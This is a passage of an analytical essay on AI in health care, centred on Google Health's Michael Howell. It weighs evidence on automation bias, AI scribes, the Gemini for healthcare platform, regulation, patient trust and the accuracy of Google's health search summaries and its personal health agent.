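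Oversight also has to work when the AI is wrong. Howell calls automation bias an important patient safety issue. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, while the others scored 84.9%. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, so training may reduce the problem but doesn't remove it.

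A doctor who relies on AI may also become worse at noticing its mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterward. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The system was also an image detector, not a language model. Other early studies suggest that relying on AI erodes skills, according to Duke AI Health's *AI Health Friday Roundup* (2026). Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about digital medicine, told Stanford Medicine that he worries about this loss of skill and about how to keep people alert when the AI is usually right.

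The most encouraging evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda built a tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reviews the record during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician makes every decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

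At first, when Penda had only switched the tool on, more than a third of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then added coaching by colleagues and feedback on how clinicians were responding, and the share fell to about a fifth. This is good support for Howell's view that a hospital has to change how people work when it introduces a tool.

At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better. That difference could be due to chance, so the study does not establish that patients recovered better with the AI. OpenAI ran the study with Penda. The reviewers judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians for fuller notes could improve the records without improving the care. Still, an AI that checks a clinician's own decision seems a better design than one that proposes an answer first, because the clinician has to think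 before seeing the AI's output.

### Who gets the time that AI saves

Tyler Johnson, a cancer doctor who co-hosts The Doctor's Art, raised a different objection with Howell. Johnson prefers electronic records to paper, but he thinks American hospitals set them up to maximize billing and left doctors with endless notes and inbox messages. He expects the same of AI and thinks that if a tool saves a doctor time, the hospital will fill that time with more work.

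Howell replied by describing the productivity paradox, the historical pattern in which a new technology brings little benefit until people reorganize work around it. The first factories to install electricity replaced the water wheel with one large motor. He said they took 15 to 20 years to put small motors where people worked, after which productivity rose. The economic historian Paul David, who made the comparison famous, put the delay nearer 40 years. Howell said the share of American hospitals with electronic records rose from 6% to more than 90% after about 2010, so the gains might now be due. He sees AI note-taking as a workaround for badly designed records, and hopes hospitals will go further and redesign the work.

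This is a plausible explanation of why electronic records have disappointed so far, but it doesn't answer Johnson's point. The paradox is about when output rises, not who benefits. Workers in a factory that produced more with small motors didn't necessarily have an easier day. Howell partly conceded this. He called the way the US introduced electronic records "a different thing", and said he worries that everyone's cost is someone else's revenue.

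A participant in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study, shared Johnson's concern, fearing that hospitals would be "using AI to cut corners" and employ fewer people. The study gives the example of software that reads scans, which a hospital can use to replace a radiologist or to give each scan a second check. The same software adds protection for the patient only when it is used as a second check.

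Note-taking is the best place to look for an answer so far, because AI scribes have spread quickly in the US. They turn the recorded conversation into a draft that the doctor edits and approves, and earlier research suggested that they shorten the time per note, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Lukac and colleagues (2025) found modest savings in a randomized trial at UCLA, described in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*. They assigned 238 doctors to one of two products or to their usual routine. One product cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual practice, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, occasionally found significant inaccuracies in the drafts, and reported one mild safety incident.

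Savings of that size are unlikely to transform a doctor's day, and early signs suggest that some of the time goes to extra work. Holmgren and colleagues, at the University of California, San Francisco, found that doctors who adopted a scribe billed for somewhat more and saw slightly more patients than doctors who didn't. The effect was small and the study was observational, but the result is in the direction Johnson predicted. An extra appointment may still be very welcome to a patient who has waited weeks for one.

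### Gemini for healthcare

On November 10, 2026, Google Cloud launched Gemini for healthcare, an agent platform that works across hospitals' and insurers' systems. The launch is a fair test of whether Google's products follow the order Howell proposed, and so far they mostly do.

The platform comes with five skills, which are packaged instructions for tasks such as summarizing a patient's records, preparing for an appointment, reviewing whether a treatment is medically necessary and checking insurance benefits, according to Pennic (2026), in *Google Cloud Launches Gemini for Healthcare as an Enterprise Agentic Orchestration Layer*. It can read records from Epic and Oracle Health, two large suppliers of medical records software, but cannot change them, so a doctor or nurse still makes every update (Constantin (2026), in *Google's Gemini for healthcare puts focus 'back on human health'*). It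 gives a source for each answer. Google offers it only as a preview in the US. Highmark Health, an early customer that owns an insurer and hospitals, had already given Google's earlier AI tools to about 14,000 of its 40,000 employees, Axios (2025) reported.

Howell also warned in 2023 that a model trained on one hospital's private data might reveal that data to another customer, according to *Google Health’s chief clinical officer envisions AI as a vital support tool* in Becker's Hospital Review. Google says it never uses customers' data to train its foundation models.

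Paperwork and care already overlap, however. Customers can add an agent that helps with cancer guidelines, and the platform sends complex clinical work to stronger models. A record summary is also a clinical tool, because doctors will make decisions based on it. Citations let a doctor check what the summary includes, but they are little help in finding what it leaves out. The platform can flag gaps and conflicts between records, and a hospital should test how many it misses.

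Prior authorization is an even clearer case, because the insurer's decision determines whether the patient gets the treatment. Howell treats it as an administrative chore, and it is a heavy one. The American Medical Association estimates that each doctor completes about 40 requests a week. Google is selling the platform to both hospitals and insurers, and it can prepare requests as well as review them. Northwell Health, another early customer, has about 400 employees who work only on fighting denials and overturn more than 90% of them, its chief executive told Fortune (Gioino (2026), in *Google launches Gemini for healthcare*). If AI helps insurers deny requests faster and hospitals appeal faster, both will look more efficient while patients wait just as long. A hospital could check for this by tracking the days from request to treatment and the share of denials that it later overturns.

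In Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*, Kurian (2026) reports that clinicians spend nearly 28 hours a week reconciling information by hand, and promises to carry multi-step tasks "through to completion with human oversight". That oversight is relatively easy to arrange while the agent can only read the record, since a person has to enter each change. This may not last, as Gupta, in a 2026 interview with theCUBE, was already describing a shift from AI that suggests to AI that acts. If Google lets the agent write to the record, a tired doctor could approve a change with one click. Before allowing that, hospitals would need to know how often doctors catch the wrong changes.

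## Earning the trust of patients and clinicians

Most patients and doctors can't test an AI model themselves, so they have to decide whether to trust the people who did. Howell's first argument for trusting Google is that it publishes its research. He told Osmosis that people often ask him why the company bothers to publish in journals such as Nature and JAMA, which are slow by its standards. He said that Google is often the first to try these systems in health care, so it wants to "show our work", and that peer review helps with "getting the math right".

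### What publication can and can't do

Publication gives outsiders something to check the company's claims against, such as the optimistic headline on Schaekermann's post about the Boston clinic study.

But reviewers see only the studies that a company chooses to run and submit. In a 2017 Cochrane review of drug and device research, Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded studies reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The usual checks on study quality did not explain the gap. A company can do its math correctly and still get a flattering result by choosing an easy comparison or a convenient outcome to measure.

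Howell has a stake in Google, so his assurance adds little to the papers. Open code adds more, because other researchers can use it to look for failures that Google had no reason to look for. Google has released the code and test materials for its personal health agent, a research system that answers questions about a user's own health data, but it has not released them for AMIE.

### Who should write the rules

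Howell told Hagen in December 2023 that AI is "too important not to regulate and regulate well", and that good rules would speed up innovation. He proposed a hub-and-spoke model in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, would set the general approach to trustworthy AI. The health department and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would adapt it to medicine, and other agencies would adapt it to their own fields. He thought separate frameworks would clash, because people's health is connected to where they shop and how they travel.

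Howell also warned that rules that differ between states or countries would probably set innovation back. He said he was no expert in regulatory design but found his colleagues' reasoning convincing. Their employer would save money if it had to follow only one set of rules, though that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

Three years later, the US has only some pieces of the system. NIST published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023, but it is voluntary. The FDA regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease, and in January 2026 it loosened its guidance on software that advises doctors and on wellness products. Congress has not passed a general AI law, but states have passed their own laws. California makes clinics tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their care, unless a licensed clinician reviewed it. Texas requires health care providers to disclose that they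 use AI in treatment, and Illinois bars AI from providing therapy. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal them.

Howell warned about this patchwork. It doesn't seem to have slowed Google much, since by March 2026 the company offered AI Mode, its conversational search, in more than 200 countries, according to PPC Land.

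Howell also asked for openness about "the places where it's strong and the places where it's weak". Since January 2025 a federal rule has required suppliers of certified medical records software to tell hospitals how they built and tested their predictive tools. The health department proposed dropping that requirement less than a year later. Even with the requirement in place, the rule did not help patients using a chatbot at home.

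Privacy law has a similar gap. Howell praised HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, as a framework that has held up well over time. But HIPAA applies to hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors, and it generally doesn't cover records that people copy into a consumer app themselves. At its March event, Google said some US users would soon be able to add their records to Fitbit's health coach. The company promises not to use the records for advertising. Other laws may still apply, but users are relying on that promise more than they would with a hospital.

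### The 4.5 billion people

On The Doctor's Art, Tyler Johnson asked Howell whether care from a bot would be as valuable as care from a person if patients rated the two equally. Howell called this "a little bit of a false dichotomy". He said 4.5 billion people have no access to essential health services, and that AI might widen access as nurse practitioners and physician assistants have done.

The number is sound, but the description is too strong. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 4.5 billion people were not *fully* covered by essential services, and their 2025 report put the figure at 4.6 billion, but many of these people get some care. The estimate is also based partly on things a chatbot can't provide, such as childhood vaccination, tuberculosis treatment and hospital beds. AI should help most where people lack advice or a diagnosis and someone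 nearby can act on it. Penda's clinics in Nairobi meet those conditions, but they already had clinicians.

Howell thinks patients who can choose between technology and a person will sometimes want one and sometimes the other. He compares this to when he lived in Chicago and loved its pizza, but sometimes ordered Domino's through an app because he didn't want to talk to anyone.

Johnson replied with a worry he had heard from the writer Christine Rosen, that contact with another person could become a luxury. Ordinary patients would see a bot, and only those who paid extra would see a doctor. Howell said he worries about inequality in health care "all the time". He suspects his relatives in rural Alabama get different cancer care from patients elsewhere, and in large parts of the world people need more than a day to reach any care, even by car. He saw no reason to expect the future to be fairer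 "unless we work on making it different". He hopes AI will take over tasks that don't need a doctor. Only physicians used to take blood pressure, for example, and now people do it at home.

That reply concedes most of the objection. Howell had recently switched from a virtual primary care doctor to one he could see in person, because he felt there was "something different there". He also said finding a primary care doctor was very hard even with his excellent insurance. People with worse insurance may not be able to make the same switch.

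The strength of his argument depends on what the bot replaces. For someone a day's travel from a clinic, even a fairly limited AI could be better than nothing, provided its mistakes don't keep them from making the trip when they need to. In a city, an insurer could use the same AI as a reason to pay for fewer doctors. A health system could measure whether patients really have a choice by recording how many ask for a person, how long they wait and whether the wait depends on their insurance.

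### Seeming empathic

When AMIE outscored doctors in consultations with actors playing patients, Howell was upset that it also scored higher on empathy and rapport. He told The Doctor's Art that the model obviously doesn't have empathy, but that people perceive the way it interacts as empathic. Later in the conversation he said more cautiously that he had no evidence that models have empathy. The distinction between having empathy and seeming empathic is useful because a patient's rating measures the patient's experience, not whether the model has empathy.

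The actors who rated AMIE did not know whether they were talking to a machine. Howell said it is an open empirical question whether people react the same way when they do know, and that early evidence suggested they don't.

The evidence since then mostly supports him, although the size of the effect varies. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical advice under different labels. People found the advice less empathic and less reliable when they thought it came from an AI. They also rated it lower when the label named a doctor working with AI, which is a problem for hospitals that hope a doctor's supervision will reassure people.

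Cavalier and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller penalty in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. They surveyed more than 1,400 members of a patient panel at Duke's health system. Respondents liked the AI's replies to patient messages better than the clinicians', and learning that an AI had written a reply cut satisfaction by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

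Both studies asked people to judge written examples, but a person with a real problem may care more about getting a clear answer quickly. *Diverging trajectories of trust in healthcare and on-line information seeking* describes a randomized study of Mo, a chatbot that gives medical advice under a physician's supervision. Patients gave Mo and physicians similar ratings for empathy and trust, but rated Mo higher for clarity. AMIE's real patients trusted it less than the actors had, probably in part because the patients knew it was an AI.

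Disclosure may therefore lose a hospital some goodwill. But if patients would trust a message less if they knew AI wrote it, the hospital has a reason to tell them. Many patients in California will never find out, because the state's disclosure rule exempts messages that a clinician has reviewed.

### A billion questions a day

Most people who use Google's health AI have no clinician with them. Hema Budaraju, who works on the quality of AI in Google Search, said in March 2026 that people ask it more than a billion health questions every day, PPC Land reported. The questions have become three times longer on average, as people describe their symptoms instead of typing a keyword. They can upload a lab report to AI Mode and ask what it means. Many searches also return an AI Overview, a generated summary above the usual links.

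In January 2026 The Guardian reported that some of these summaries were misleading. A search for the normal range of liver blood tests returned "masses of numbers, little context" and did not account for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, according to Tom's Guide's *We work to make broad improvements*. A person with a serious liver problem could think their result was normal. Another summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which is potentially dangerous because these patients often struggle to keep their weight up and need the calories to get through treatment.

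Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* reported that Google removed the summaries for two liver searches. Slightly reworded versions of those searches could still produce a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Removing the summary for one phrasing does little to fix the problem because users can ask the same question in many ways.

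Google replied that "the vast majority" of its summaries are accurate, UnHerd reported. This may well be true. A newspaper looking for bad answers will find some, but that doesn't show how common they are. Still, Google's reply is not very reassuring at this scale, because if summaries answered half of those billion questions and 99% were fine, five million a day would be misleading.

Better estimates exist for related problems. In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reported that one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the sources cited. That figure covers all topics, and an unsupported claim can still be true. In *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, Houston (2026) reported a test of five chatbots, including Gemini, in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". Neither figure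 is an error rate for health answers in Search. An independent estimate of that rate would be more useful than individual examples.

### The personal health agent

Google has published much more about its personal health agent. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature on October 21, describes its three parts. One analyzes the user's data, one supplies medical knowledge and one coaches the user toward a goal. A coordinating program chooses which of them should work on a question. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, built the agent on Gemini 2.0 and tested it with data from Fitbits, blood tests and questionnaires.

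The 17% figure that Diaz reported comes from one of the 11 tasks, in which the medical part of the agent wrote health summaries for 30 people. Five clinicians judged how much harm each summary could do. They saw little or no potential for harm in 83% of cases, mild harm in 15% and moderate to severe harm in 2%. Since 2% of 30 summaries is less than one summary, the percentages must count the clinicians' individual ratings. The ratings don't measure whether anyone was actually harmed. With so few summaries, the true rate of serious problems could be much higher or lower.

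Seventeen ordinary users compared the medical part's answers to personalized questions with those of plain Gemini. They judged the medical part's answers trustworthy 97% of the time, against 39% for Gemini. On more than 2,000 exam questions, however, the medical part was 83.6% accurate, against 81.8% for Gemini. The tasks were different, and personal detail and better citations are good reasons to trust an answer more. Still, trust rose far more than tested knowledge did, which suggests that users' trust is a poor guide to accuracy.

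The 45 people who tried the full agent and two simpler systems also noticed much less difference between them than health coaches who read the same conversations. Heydari and colleagues write that some of the differences the coaches saw are critical to safe guidance. A company that relied on users' ratings to improve its product could miss those differences.

Symptoms were the hardest part. When given 2,000 people's descriptions of their own symptoms, the agent put the right diagnosis first 46% of the time, which was better than an earlier Google system. The researchers say the agent is a prototype for wellness and should not diagnose anyone. They want future versions to detect high-risk questions and hand them to a clinician.

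That safeguard is needed. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* describes a Nature Medicine study in which Mount Sinai researchers tested a rival product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, on scenarios written by clinicians. It failed to escalate half of the emergencies. Someone alone at home probably won't catch such a mistake, though a nurse in a clinic might.

The study also could not show whether the agent makes anyone healthier. The 45 users each played a person from the dataset whose health resembled their own, so none of them had to act on the advice. Heydari and colleagues acknowledge this and call for longer studies of people using the agent for their own health. They also note that the data came from Fitbit users, who are unlikely to resemble the 4.5 billion people Howell has in mind.

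### The same standard at home?

The paper describes the agent's weaknesses fairly openly, as Howell said developers should. But the agent is a prototype, and Google's public products have much less evidence behind them. Andy Boxall reviewed the Google Health app's new features and found value in them, but he was worried that it was unclear how well they work (Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*). Users have also complained of wrong nutrition facts in the app's food tracking, according to TechRadar's *It is full of incorrect nutrition facts*. These are individual experiences, and a proper study might find that the app works better than they suggest.

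Howell uses repeated randomized trials to tell "shiny from works" in clinics. The AI answers in Google Search fall short of that standard, because Google released AI summaries to the US public in May 2024 without publishing a trial of what happened to the people who read them. Search is also within Howell's area, since he says his clinical team works on it.

Google bases its case for trust on its process. It says that it aligns its models with clinical guidelines, stress-tests their reasoning and tone, and draws on good sources, including medical partners in India and Japan for local information. It also says it acts when a summary lacks context. Google Research says the company upholds "the highest standards of accuracy". These precautions are sensible, but Google is only describing its efforts, and Howell spent his career in hospital quality checking whether hospitals' efforts worked.

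A story Howell told Osmosis is a better defense. A second-grade teacher typed what she overheard into Google, and seven of the top ten results named microscopic polyangiitis, a rare disease that damages small blood vessels. She told his intensive care team that her husband had it, and the doctors suspected it too. Howell wants everyone to have that kind of access to information. On this view, Search should be compared with what people would otherwise read, which is often worse, and demanding a trial before anyone can look up a symptom would be unreasonable.

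The comparison with ordinary search is fair, but the story isn't really about AI summaries. The teacher had ten results to compare and a team of specialists to correct her if she was wrong. An AI summary replaces several sources with one confidently worded answer, and its reader may never call a doctor.

Nobody can settle the matter at the moment because, as Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, harm from AI guidance leaves no record outside the platform. Users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure it. A hospital that introduced a new tool without a way to track such harm would be ignoring Howell's advice about balancing measures.

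Google could do much better without waiting for a regulator. It could recruit volunteers, show AI summaries to a random half of them and ordinary links to the rest, then ask both groups a few weeks later what they had understood, whether they had seen a doctor and how their health was. Google gets a billion questions a day, so it could easily find enough people.
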